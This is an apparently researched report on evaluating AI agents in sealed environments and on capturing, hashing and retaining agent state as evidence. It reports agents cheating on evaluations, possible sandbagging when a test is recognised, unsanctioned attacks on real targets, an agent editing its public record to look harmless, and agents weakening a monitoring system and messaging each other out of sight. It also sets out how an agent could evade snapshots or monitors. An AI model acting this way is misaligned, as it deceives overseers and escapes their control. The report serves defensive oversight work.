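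Some of what an attacker can use is harder to copy into an isolated test environment, including leaked passwords, newly published descriptions of flaws and employees who can be tricked by email. A test that leaves these out can't show how well an agent would exploit them.

An isolated cluster also has a fixed number of chips. A laboratory with a small one may have to stop its agents early or run fewer of them, which can make a model look weaker than it is. AISI found in 2026 that raising the usual limits on an agent's computing power changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve.

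But open internet access can also make test results inaccurate, because an agent may find the answer online, which raises its score without showing that it could solve the problem. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An air gap prevents an agent from looking up answers online, but the agent may still cheat by finding the scorer's files inside the test environment.

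### How recognising a test changes the result

Realism also matters because a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. The agent in the OpenClaw experiment worked out that it was in a sandboxed evaluation, and AISI warns that such an agent might deliberately do badly to hide what it can do. The experiment doesn't show how often agents recognise a test or how much doing so changes the results.

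A simple calculation shows why both matter. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate *a* when it thinks its situation is real and at a rate *b* when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share *q* of the tests, evaluators will measure a rate of

(1 − *q*)*a* + *qb*.

If *a* is 20 percent, *b* is 2 percent and the model recognises 80 percent of the tests, the evaluators will measure 5.6 percent, less than a third of the real rate.

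The error can also go the other way, because a model that thinks its targets are imaginary may see no harm in attacking them and do so more freely. Irregular's models seem to have attacked a real company partly because they mistook it for part of the test. AISI says it cannot be certain when the agent in its own incident understood it was acting in the real world.

In simulations in September 2026, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web reported that Astra did so in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluators can therefore observe the behavior without exposing real people to it. But these tests don't measure how recognising the simulation affects the models' behavior, so neither figure can be taken as the rate on the live internet. To estimate that effect, evaluators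 would need to run the same task in simulations that differ in how real they look.

### Making a closed test more realistic

Evaluators can build a small imitation internet inside the boundary, with copies of websites, package repositories and a code-hosting service. Staff or other AI models can play the people an agent might contact. This would have let AISI see its agent pressure a software maintainer without involving a real maintainer. But the imitation takes work to maintain, and an agent may notice that its search engine covers only 200 companies or that nobody has posted anything for a week.

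Engineers can save work by recording a real service's replies to certain requests and playing them back during the test. This works well for a weather service or a package download, where the same request usually gets a similar reply. But if the agent creates an account or asks a question nobody recorded, the test service has to return an error or a made-up reply.

Another option is to allow a few real destinations. Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA sin convertir a terceros en parte del* summarises a proposal by Ava Callegari to test in stages. Evaluators would begin with simulated networks and imitation services, then move to monitored environments with authorised destinations and decoy data. They would use outside systems only in exceptional cases, with an explicit list of destinations.

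That order makes sense because an agent that attacks strangers in the simulation gives evaluators a reason not to connect it. However, an agent that behaves well there may have recognised the simulation. A short list of approved destinations isn't enough either, as OpenAI's experience with Artifactory shows. Evaluators also have to find out what each destination can connect to and whether agents can leave messages there.

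Live monitoring can limit the damage from any connection that remains. Anthropic has built a classifier, a program that sorts actions into permitted and suspicious ones, to detect unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test. CNA reports that the classifier blocks a suspicious action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In a hacking test, though, such a monitor must distinguish attacks on the intended target from attacks on the sandbox. If it stops too many legitimate attacks, the test will understate the agent's ability.

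Monitoring is also hard to staff. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that AI companies now rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests. He cited the volume of data that researchers would otherwise have to read. The federal agencies caution against relying on AI monitors alone.

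That caution seems justified because AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. Live monitoring can help a laboratory catch mistakes in a closed test, but it's a poor reason to leave a connection open.

### What AISI changed before resuming

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. It announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (October 1, 2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work. Several teams had worked on the changes with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

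AISI says it has made the three changes it promised in August: tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring of evaluations, and a review of how it designs the tests and their environments. Under the August plan, the monitoring can block out-of-bounds actions as well as report them.

The review of test design addresses the faulty prompt, another cause of the incident. AISI planned extra checks that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route. It also wants evaluators to limit in advance how far a model could go beyond its task.

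AISI calls these changes a first phase, and some evaluations are still on hold. In August it also committed to auditing past tests for similar behavior it might have missed, and said it intended to work with METR on an independent review. The new arrangement still permits internet access when staff can justify it, so its safety depends on how strictly AISI applies that rule and how well the monitoring works.

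### How isolation can shut out outside evaluators

Outside evaluators need access to the systems that developers most want to isolate. If a model exists only in a sealed room, an evaluator can't log in remotely or use an ordinary laptop. The developer may have to screen the evaluator, import the test software and provide an escort, which leaves less time for the evaluation.

Evaluators often have little time to test a model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. With limited time and access, evaluators are more likely to miss a dangerous capability. They can also overestimate one, because they have less chance to repeat tests and investigate odd results.

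Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access:

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | Information they receive | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send requests and read the outputs | Minimal | A minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Also see some internal values, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
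| AL3 | Examine all the internals and fine-tune the model | Comprehensive | A very large jump, or a release decision that depends on the results |

Access at AL3 conflicts most with isolation, because evaluators might steal the weights or alter the model. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers give evaluators controlled tools for examining the model without direct access to its weights. Other safeguards include temporary accounts, activity logs for each visitor, and on-site rooms for reading sensitive documents. Secure enclaves (protected computing environments) could let evaluators run tests without seeing everything inside, but existing versions need all parties to be online at the same time.

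An air-gapped room could give visitors more access in some respects, because a developer might let them examine a model's internals where they can't send a copy out over a network. They could work at a terminal there and submit their notes for review before leaving. But the developer shouldn't control that review alone, because it could use security as an excuse to remove an embarrassing finding.

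*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) addresses the same problem. The report, written for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It assesses six types of access, from sending requests to using the developer's computing infrastructure, against seven risks, including theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen passwords and access that continues after the evaluation should have ended. It gives each combination a rough severity rating, so that a developer can choose safeguards for the access it is granting instead of refusing access altogether.

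Hurel and colleagues assign each safeguard to the developer, the evaluator or both. They want the industry to agree on common terms and levels of access, adopt shared security standards, and revise them as threats change. Google supported the project, and developers have an interest in how strict the rules become. The severity ratings are expert judgements, so they are better for planning than for estimating the likelihood of theft. The report covers only private companies and independent researchers, so its framework doesn't settle what access a government body like AISI should have.

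Developers have begun to impose stricter conditions on outside testing. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic requires outside testers to use hardened sandboxes without internet access, look for flaws before a test and monitor it continuously. OpenAI has said it will review outside testers' requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping a test, according to CyberScoop.

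These are sensible precautions after the Irregular incidents, but small evaluators may struggle to pay for them. Resources vary widely even among government bodies. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that AISI has £360 million in government backing and roughly 100 staff, while its US counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. Developers could reduce this difference by lending evaluators a secure test site, as long as the evaluators can inspect it and choose their own tests.

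Good security doesn't guarantee that testers will have access to models. The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. In September, AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organization outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The UK's AI minister later confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology can't assume it will always have access.

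## How the full state of an AI system is captured

Capturing an AI system's state takes more than copying a file, because the state sits on several machines and keeps changing while they run.

### What a complete copy includes

| Part of the state | What is lost without it |
|---|---|
| Model weights and any adapters (small sets of extra weights that change a model's behavior) | Nobody can run the model that acted. With the wrong adapter, engineers would study a different model |
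| Optimiser state, if the model was in training (figures the training program keeps for every weight) | The model still answers, but its training can't continue as it would have |
| Context | Nobody can test why the agent took its next step |
| KV cache | Only time, in most cases, because the server can recompute it |
| Memory files | Notes and plans from earlier sessions |
| Harness code and settings | Which instructions and tools the model had, and how the harness shortened its history |
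| Sampler settings and random seed (these control how the server picks each token from the model's probabilities) | The restored agent may choose differently at the first step |
| Disks and memory of the virtual machines | Files, background programs, and passwords that exist only in memory |
| Pending tool calls | Whether an action took place. The restored agent may repeat it |
| Versions of software, drivers and hardware | The copy may not load, or may compute slightly different results |

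Restarting an agent from an incomplete copy of its state often fails. In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) took 50 command-line tasks that an agent had completed, interrupted each at a random point and tried several ways of recovering. When they restored only the chat history and replayed the agent's original commands, 6 percent of the tasks succeeded. Restoring the files as well raised this to 48 percent. The remaining tasks probably failed because they needed programs that had been running in memory.

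When a live model chose the commands, the figures were 28 and 34 percent. The agent may notice that something is missing and try to repair it, making the run differ further from the original. An investigator would then see the agent reacting to a broken environment, which is poor evidence of why it acted as it did in the real one.

Popular agent software saves only part of the state. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts 12 systems by what they restore. LangGraph and CrewAI, two toolkits for building agents, save the conversation and the agent's progress through its task. The agents Hermes and Cline save project files, although Hermes skips any file over 10 MB. E2B, which provides cloud sandboxes, saves a sandbox's disk and memory. None of them restores outside services that the agent has changed.

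UK AISI's Inspect has a similar feature. According to *Agent Checkpointing*, it saves the agent's messages, selected folders and the event history, but not the memory of running programs. It never copies folders named .cache, and by default it deletes the checkpoints once the evaluation finishes successfully. These choices are reasonable for recovering from a crash but don't suit an investigation, because an agent could keep its tools in a .cache folder, and an evaluation can finish before anyone knows that the agent misbehaved.

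### The steps of a capture

In the running example, the engineers first pause everything that can change the state. The best time to pause is between tool calls, when no command is half finished, and Inspect always waits for that point. But a ten-minute command can then delay the snapshot by ten minutes, which is too long if the agent is attacking something. In an incident, the engineers have to pause in the middle of a command and record that command as pending.

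Next, the engineers copy the memory of the processors and accelerators, then the disks, before letting anything run again. The copies of the memory and the disks have to reflect the same moment. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, point out that a running program has files open and relies on assumptions about what is on the disk. If the engineers copied the memory at 12:00 and let the system run until they copied the disk at 12:01, the restored program might look for a file it deleted in between.

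A mismatch can also mislead people. Wu, Li and colleagues describe a coding agent that removes malware from a project, scans the project and records that it passed. If someone restores the old files but keeps the agent's newer notes, the malware returns, but the notes still describe the project as clean.

The engineers then record the versions of the harness, operating system, drivers and accelerators, with a hash of each software file where possible. Finally, they either resume the system, as they usually do after a routine snapshot, or leave it stopped.

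Pending tool calls need particular care because restoring an agent doesn't undo its effects on outside systems. Wu, Li and colleagues demonstrated an attack in which restoring a LangGraph agent led it to make the same payment twice. For each call, the snapshot should therefore record what the agent requested, whether the request was sent and what response it received.

*ACRFence* (2026) proposes logging every irreversible call and its response. If a restored agent repeats a call, the software returns the recorded response instead of carrying out the action again. If the agent changes something important, such as the recipient, the software blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the run. A language model decides whether two calls are equivalent, so this protection can presumably fail.

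*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reverses changes on remote services, for example by keeping the original values of database rows that an agent alters. The system added 1 to 3 percent to the time agents took on system and database administration tasks. After an incident, investigators should copy the altered database before anyone reverses the changes, because reversing them also removes evidence.

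A snapshot is only as reliable as the machine that takes it. The agent in the example controls the server underneath the virtual machines, where engineers would normally run the snapshot software. The agent could hide a program from that software or alter the copy. If the virtual disks are on a separate storage unit, the engineers can copy them directly from that unit. They should treat any memory copy made through the compromised server as possibly false.

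### Tools for ordinary programs and virtual machines

CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace) is an open-source tool that freezes programs on a Linux computer and writes them to disk. It saves their memory, threads, files and network connections, according to CRIU's *GPU Checkpointing*. A virtual machine snapshot is taken one level lower, by the hypervisor, and saves the whole virtual machine, including its operating system. This copy is larger but more useful for an investigation, because it includes any programs the agent has hidden from the operating system.

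Dong and colleagues timed several sandboxes while an agent repaired software. E2B took 1.07 seconds to save its virtual machine and 0.42 seconds to restore it. CubeSandbox, a similar product, took 0.84 and 0.64 seconds. Dong and colleagues' own sandbox, DeltaBox, took about 11 milliseconds to save and usually about 2 to restore.

DeltaBox is faster mainly because it copies only what has changed. Between steps, an average of 12 percent of the process memory and about 0.005 percent of the files changed. DeltaBox also copies this data while the agent waits for the model's next reply, so the agent loses no time.

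Taking many snapshots at once is much slower. Wu, Chang and colleagues found that ZFS, a file system with built-in snapshots, took at most 22 milliseconds to snapshot files, even under heavy load. But 64 simultaneous CRIU copies of programs using 1 GB each took 47 seconds on a fast local drive. A laboratory that wants to pause a thousand agents at once should spread the copying over many machines.

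### Tools for accelerators

CRIU can't save an accelerator's memory on its own, so it relies on plugins that use the manufacturers' software. For NVIDIA's chips, this is a utility called cuda-checkpoint. It blocks new work on the accelerator, waits for current work to finish, copies the accelerator's memory into the computer's main memory and releases the accelerator. CRIU can then save the whole program as it would an ordinary one. To restore the program, the tools reverse these steps.

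*CRIUgpu* (Stoyanov, Spišaková and colleagues, 2025) combined the two tools and tested them on a program training the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 model. With 54 GB of data on one H100, a widely used NVIDIA accelerator, the snapshot took 77.4 seconds and restoring it took 38.8 seconds. The part of the program on the ordinary processor was frozen for 50.5 seconds during the snapshot. Most of that time was spent writing to a hard disk, so faster storage would probably shorten the pause considerably.

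NVIDIA's utility causes some of the delay. When a smaller model's training program filled 58 GB of accelerator memory, the utility took about 28 seconds to copy it into main memory, or roughly 2 GB per second. Finn's *Reverse-engineering NVIDIA's cuda-checkpoint for faster cold starts* also found that transfers ran far below the connection's speed.

CRIUgpu can restore a snapshot taken on NVIDIA accelerators only on the same type and number of accelerators, so a laboratory needs matching spares. If work on the accelerator hasn't finished after 10 seconds, CRIUgpu by default cancels the snapshot and tries to let the program continue. A program that kept the accelerator busy might therefore be able to prevent a snapshot.

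When Stoyanov and colleagues published their paper, the utility also didn't support NVIDIA's standard library for communication between accelerators, which programs spread over several servers typically use. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and takes up 810 GB at two bytes per weight. A typical server with eight 80 GB accelerators can hold only 640 GB in accelerator memory. For models of this size, engineers may have to save the parts separately.

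PhoenixOS copies the memory while the accelerator keeps working. *ParallelGPUOS* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2024), titled after an earlier name for the system, describes how PhoenixOS first stops the program for no more than a millisecond. If the program is then about to overwrite data that PhoenixOS has not yet copied, PhoenixOS saves the old contents first. The snapshot therefore shows the state at the moment of the stop.

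Ordinary processors have hardware that helps track which data changes during copying, but accelerators largely lack it, so PhoenixOS has to determine from each command which data that command will change. In a test that moved a running 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model between machines, PhoenixOS cut the interruption from 7.9 seconds to 0.4 seconds. This is useful for routine snapshots, but after an alert, letting the program continue during copying is usually a disadvantage.

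### How large the copies are

The sizes for Llama 3.1 405B follow from its published design. For each token, the model stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, in each of its 126 layers. Each list has eight groups of 128 numbers.

| What is stored | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 405 billion × 2 bytes | 810 GB |
| KV cache for one token | 2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes | 0.52 MB |
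| KV cache for a full context window | 516,096 bytes × 131,072 tokens | 68 GB |
| Training state | 405 billion × 14 bytes | 5.7 TB |
| List of tokens in a full window | 131,072 × 4 bytes | 0.52 MB |

The 14 bytes in the training state consist of two for the working copy of each weight, four for a more precise copy, and four each for two running averages that the optimiser keeps. Other estimates are close. Glenn K. Lockwood uses 16 bytes as a rule of thumb, which would give 6.5 TB. The memory manufacturer Micron reports that the smallest checkpoint in an industry storage test is 105 GB, or about 13 bytes for each of the model's 8 billion parameters.

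The time needed to save 5.7 TB depends almost entirely on the storage. StorageReview's *MLPerf Storage v3.0* reports that one type of cloud storage wrote checkpoints at up to 133 GiB per second. At that speed, the save would take about 40 seconds, while a single hard disk writing 200 MB per second would take nearly eight hours. An air-gapped laboratory that wants to snapshot training runs therefore needs fast storage inside the gap.

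### Why a list of tokens can replace the cache

The KV cache is the easiest part to leave out of a snapshot, because it depends only on the weights and the tokens so far. Engineers who have both can run the tokens through the model again and get the same cache, apart from small numerical differences. They don't need the random seed for this step, because the tokens already include the model's earlier replies.

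Running one token through a model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight. A full context window of 131,072 tokens therefore takes about 10¹⁷ operations, plus those for relating the tokens to one another. Sixteen H100s could probably do this in about half a minute, less time than some of the snapshots above took.

Storing the agents' token lists instead of their caches takes far less space. A hundred agents running from the same weights with full context windows would have 6.8 TB of cache, but their token lists would take up only 52 MB. One copy of the weights and a log of the tokens is therefore often enough to capture the model's state, but engineers still have to copy the disks and memory of the agents' virtual machines.

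The log must identify the adapter in use and contain the exact tokens the model processed, after any shortening by the harness. Even then, a recomputed cache can't reveal tampering with the original. If the agent in the running example took over a machine that holds its weights and altered the cache, recomputing the cache would produce the unaltered values. Investigators who suspect such tampering need a copy of the machine's actual memory.

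### Snapshots of several agents

When agents communicate, the copies of their states must be consistent with each other. Suppose engineers copy agent A at 12:00:00 and agent B at 12:00:05. At 12:00:02, A sends B a password it has found, and B receives it a second later. B's copy contains the message, but A's copy has no record of sending it, so an investigator might wrongly conclude that the message came from a third agent. If the engineers restore both copies, A may send the password again, and B will have it twice.

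If they instead copy A after it sends the message and B before the message arrives, A's copy records a message that B's copy lacks. The system could have been in this state, because the message was still in transit. However, the snapshot has to include the message, or a restored B will never receive it.

A snapshot is consistent if every message that it records as received is also recorded as sent. If *C* is the set of events that the copies include, then for every message *m*,

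receive(*m*) ∈ *C* implies send(*m*) ∈ *C*.

*Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) describes how to take a snapshot of a distributed system without stopping the whole system. One process records its own state and immediately sends a marker along each of its outgoing connections. When another process first receives a marker, it records its own state and sends markers in the same way. After recording its state, each process also saves any message that arrives on a connection before that connection's marker, because those messages were in transit when the snapshot was taken.

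In the example, A records its state at 12:00:00 and sends B a marker. A sends the password two seconds later. The connection delivers messages in order, so B receives the marker first and records its state before the password arrives. Neither copy contains the message, so the two copies are consistent.

The combined state may never have existed at any single moment. Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo give an example in which it matches none of the states the system passed through, although the system could have reached it from the starting state and gone on from it to the final one. That is good enough for a restart, but investigators shouldn't treat the snapshot as a record of the whole system at one instant, and they need logs to establish when things happened.

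The method also requires engineers to know every channel the agents use. OpenAI's agents left messages for each other in a package store, so markers sent directly between the agents would have missed the messages waiting there. The engineers would have had to include the store as a separate process. *Asynchronous Checkpoint for Eventually Consistent Databases* (2025) notes that each process also has to record its state as if in an instant. This is difficult when a copy takes a minute.

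In a sealed room, it is probably simpler to pause every machine and resume none until the engineers have copied them all. The copies will be consistent even if the machines don't pause at exactly the same time. A paused machine can't send messages, so any message that another machine received before its own pause was sent before the sender paused, and the sender's copy includes the sending. Engineers can recover messages that were still in transit from a recording of the internal network traffic. However, the whole test stops until the slowest copy is finished.

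### How often to take a snapshot

In training, hardware failures largely determine the interval. According to *DataStates-LLM* (2026), the training of Llama 3 405B on 16,000 accelerators ran into a failure every 2.8 hours. If a checkpoint costs *C* minutes of work and failures occur every *M* minutes on average, a standard approximation for the interval that wastes the least time is

*T* = √(2*CM*).

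VAST Data's *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training* describes a run with an 800-billion-parameter model in which copying a checkpoint took a median of 3.6 minutes. With that as *C* and 168 minutes as *M*, the formula gives an interval of about 35 minutes, close to the run's 40 minutes between checkpoints. The match is partly luck, because the figures come from different runs and the copying overlapped with training.

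The formula minimises lost computing time, but investigators care more about what appears and disappears between two snapshots. If a file exists for *d* minutes and snapshots occur every *T* minutes, the chance that a snapshot includes it is *d*/*T*, provided that *d* is less than *T* and the file's timing is unrelated to the snapshot schedule. With snapshots every 15 minutes, a script that an agent deletes after two minutes has a 13 percent chance of being captured. An agent that knows the schedule can reduce the chance to zero by creating and deleting the script between snapshots, so irregular intervals are safer.

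Taking a full snapshot after every step would catch much more, but it slows tasks down and takes a lot of storage. In the tests by Wu, Chang and colleagues, an agent's step had a median length of 3.3 seconds, and a task took about 117 steps. With 96 sandboxes on one machine, copying everything after each step made tasks take up to 3.78 times as long. If the imitation company has ten virtual machines with 8 GB of memory each, 117 full copies of the memory take up 9.4 TB. Copying only the changes would reduce this to about 1.2 TB, if 12 percent of the memory changed at each step as it did in the DeltaBox tests.

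Crab checks what each step changed and skips the snapshot if a restart wouldn't need those changes. More than 75 percent of steps needed no snapshot. But an agent may read a password file without changing anything on the computer, so investigators also need a log, because a snapshot schedule built for recovery can skip one of the steps they care about most.

The alternative is to take fewer snapshots and keep a complete log of events between them. The log has to include every model reply, tool result and network message, and details such as clock readings and random numbers. Engineers can then, in principle, start from the last snapshot before the moment they want to examine and replay the logged events up to that point.

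This takes up much less space but makes restoring slower. In the comparison by Dong and colleagues, recovering a sandbox by copying its files, restarting the agent and repeating its actions took 14.2 seconds, while restoring the virtual machine snapshots took less than one second. A bigger problem is that this method, like Anthropic's session log, can miss what background programs do.

For the running example, combining methods seems best. The laboratory could copy the disks after every step, since that uses few resources, and the memory every few minutes at irregular times. It could also take a full snapshot before each risky stage of the test and after every alert, and keep the log running throughout.

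Inspect can save checkpoints at intervals of turns, time or tokens, and by default it saves one about every 500,000 tokens. With a budget of 100 million tokens, an attempt at AISI's simulated corporate attack would produce about 200 checkpoints. If a checkpoint fails, Inspect normally logs a warning and lets the evaluation continue. A laboratory that wants the checkpoints as evidence should set Inspect to end the attempt when a checkpoint fails, and to keep the files afterwards.

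## How a snapshot is made unalterable and kept

The files from a capture are good evidence only if nobody can change or delete them. Ransomware groups often destroy a victim's backups before demanding payment, because a company that can restore its data has less reason to pay. AI agents have started to interfere with records too. AISI reports that when someone publicly challenged its agent's malicious code in July 2026, the agent edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened an internal monitoring system after they "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

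People can also destroy evidence by accident. When OpenAI rebuilt its Artifactory server in July, it also cleared the message board the agents had made there.

Laboratories therefore combine several protections. In the running example, the most worrying attacker is an agent with administrator rights on the main cluster, because it can do anything there that staff can do from a keyboard.

### Hashes and hash trees

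The capture software should compute a cryptographic hash of each file while copying it, so that staff can recompute the hash later and compare the two. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 32-byte hash for a file of any size.

The comparison catches disk errors, failed copies and careless edits. It doesn't stop the agent in the example, which could alter a file, compute the new hash and overwrite the old one. At least one copy of the hash therefore has to be kept where the agent can't overwrite it. The hash is only 64 letters and digits, so the operator can copy it onto paper.

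With a single hash for the 810 GB of Llama 3.1 weights, an engineer would have to read the entire file to check any part of it. A hash tree avoids this:

1. The software splits the file into 810 blocks of 1 GB and hashes each one. These 810 hashes are the leaves of the tree.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 405 hashes. A hash without a partner moves up unchanged.
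3. It repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. That takes ten rounds, because 810 is more than 2⁹ (512) and less than 2¹⁰ (1,024).

To check block 300, an engineer hashes it, combines the result with the neighbouring hash, hashes the pair, and continues up to the root. If the result matches a trusted copy of the root, the block is unaltered. The check needs at most one neighbouring hash from each round, so the proof takes up

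10 × 32 bytes = 320 bytes.

The tree has 1,619 hashes and takes up about 52 KB. On a hard disk that reads 200 MB per second, checking one block takes about five seconds, and checking all 810 takes more than an hour.

The proof covers only the block being checked. If an attacker has altered one block, an engineer who checks ten at random has a 1.2 percent chance of finding it, so engineers should still hash the full file before restoring it.

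Short proofs are most useful for sharing evidence. If the tree covers a whole snapshot, a laboratory can give an outside investigator one block of a virtual disk and its proof. The investigator can confirm that the block belongs to the snapshot without receiving the weights.

### Signatures and trusted timestamps

A digital signature links the root hash to whoever approved it. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An attacker who replaces the files and their hashes can't produce a valid signature for them without the private key. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026) notes that the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its partners recommended digital signatures in 2025 for protecting data used by AI systems.

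If the private key is on the main cluster, the agent can take it. Moving the key to a separate device gives limited protection if the device signs whatever the cluster sends, because the agent can submit a false snapshot. The device should sign only when a person requests a capture or one is scheduled, and it should number each signature so that extra ones are easy to spot.

A trusted timestamp is a signed statement from an independent service that a particular hash existed by a particular time. It stops someone who steals the signing key on Friday from backdating a false snapshot to Wednesday. But a timestamp doesn't show that the snapshot is recent, since an attacker could prepare a false one on Monday and submit it on Wednesday. Someone outside the cluster can rule this out by giving the engineers, just before the capture, a random number to include in the snapshot.

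The timestamping service can stay outside the air gap. The laboratory can send the hash out through the data diode that carries its logs, and store the signed reply with those logs outside the gap.

### Append-only logs

The log between snapshots needs protection while it is still growing. In the late 1990s, the cryptographers Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey worked on this problem for a log on a machine that an attacker might later take over, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* and again in the journal article *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999).

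Each entry includes a hash that depends on all the entries before it. Slightly simplified, the hash for entry *j* is

*Y*ⱼ = H(*Y*ⱼ₋₁, entry *j*).

The machine then uses a secret key *A*ⱼ to compute an authentication code for *Y*ⱼ, which nobody can produce without that key. Immediately afterwards it replaces the key with

*A*ⱼ₊₁ = H(*A*ⱼ)

and erases the old one. A trusted machine elsewhere has the first key, so it can recompute all the later ones and check every entry.

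Suppose the agent takes over the server at 14:00. It finds the current key, but it can't run the hash backwards to get the earlier keys. If it rewrites an entry from 13:40, the authentication code will no longer match. If it deletes entries, it can't create valid replacements, and the trusted machine will detect the gap when the two machines next communicate.

Schneier and Kelsey note that no method can protect entries written after an attacker takes over the machine, because the attacker then decides what it writes. Cryptography also can't prevent deletion, and it can reveal deletion only if the machine eventually contacts the trusted one. They point out that a reliable, fast and constantly available channel to the trusted machine would remove the problem, because the machine could send each entry as soon as it was written. A laboratory with a diode for its logs has roughly such a channel,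 so the hash chain mainly protects entries that are waiting to cross the diode.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) replaced the chain with a hash tree that grows as new entries arrive. To prove that a log of 80 million events contains a randomly chosen event, a classic hash chain might need 800 MB of data, while the paper's prototype needed 3 KB. The prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, or 10,500 if other hardware computed the signatures.

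Crosby and Wallach also assumed a stronger attacker, a log server that may be dishonest from the start. Such a server could show one history to the developer and another to an outside evaluator. They therefore require the server to publish a signed root after each new entry. When challenged, it must also prove that a given event is in the log, or that the current log extends an earlier version without changing it. Auditors must examine the log and compare the roots they receive, or tampering will go undetected.

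This method is already in wide use. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, uses it (Nordberg, 2014, *Auditable logs?*). An AI developer could similarly send each day's root hash to a government institute or an auditor. The hash would reveal nothing practical about the model, but the outside body could detect it if the developer later rewrote an embarrassing log.

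### Write-once storage and retention locks

To prevent deletion, a laboratory needs storage that does not allow it. Schneier and Kelsey suggest write-once discs or a paper printout. They mention that Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who tracked an intruder through a laboratory's computers in the 1980s, attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. Write-once discs are still practical for a few snapshots, since Llama's 810 GB of weights would fit on nine 100 GB discs.

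For larger amounts of data, laboratories can use ordinary disks with a retention lock. When the storage unit receives a file, it records an expiry date and rejects any command to change or delete the file before then. Many products have a weaker mode, in which selected administrators can remove the lock, and a strict mode, in which nobody can shorten the retention period. Evidence needs the strict mode, because an agent that controls the cluster may have obtained one of those administrators' passwords.

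A strict lock stops an agent that can only send the storage unit ordinary commands. It may fail against one that can replace the unit's software, wipe its disks through a management port or set its clock forward to the lock's expiry date. Crosby and Wallach similarly noted that the security of the "write only" appliances of their time depended on the appliance working correctly. In the sealed room, the unit should have its own clock, and its management port shouldn't connect to the agent's network.

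An agent can also abuse the lock by filling the storage unit with junk. The staff can't delete the junk, so the next real snapshot will fail. A limit on how much each machine can write per hour would prevent this, with an alert when a machine gets close to the limit.

### Separate administrators and an offline copy

All of these protections can fail if one person or one stolen password controls every copy. The laboratory should keep a second copy under different administrators. NSA's *Best Practices Guide for Cyber Hygiene* (2026) lists "assume breach" and "least privilege" among its general principles. Applying both, the designers assume that an attacker already controls the main cluster and give its accounts no rights over the second copy.

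Separate staff are not enough if both storage units check passwords against the same identity server. The agent in the example could take over that server, create an administrator account and log in to the second unit. The second unit therefore needs its own accounts. It should also pull snapshots from the first unit, so that the main cluster never holds a password to the second unit.

This arrangement protects against a single dishonest employee as well as the agent. The two groups can strengthen it with what Schneier and Kelsey call a hash lattice, in which separate machines regularly write each other's latest log hashes into their own logs. Anyone rewriting Wednesday's history would then have to change the records on every machine that received a hash.

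The last copy should be offline, on discs or tape in a locked room away from the machines. An agent can't reach it over a network, whatever permissions the agent has. A person with a key can still get to it, so the room needs a two-person rule and an entry log. The offline copy is also only as recent as the last delivery. If staff deliver one each evening, an agent that destroys everything else at 17:00 erases most of a day's data. Staff also need to restore an offline copy occasionally on a spare machine, since they may otherwise discover that a disc or tape is unreadable only when they need it.

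### How long to keep a snapshot

In 2024, NSA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies advised organizations that deploy AI systems to use immutable backup storage, especially for logs. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the voluntary guidance NIST, NSA and CISA published in October, is closer to the running example because it covers training and testing. It includes practices for securing monitors and for collecting and retaining evidence. According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies want operators to preserve the weights and surrounding environments to the extent an investigation needs them.

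CISA also published a general guide to logging in August. According to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026), the guide separates data that staff must be able to search immediately, data they can retrieve more slowly, and data that needs immutable storage as evidence. The baseline for US federal agencies is six months of searchable logs and a year of retrievable ones. CISA warns against keeping only the version of events that an analysis platform has processed on arrival, since investigators may need details that the processing removed.

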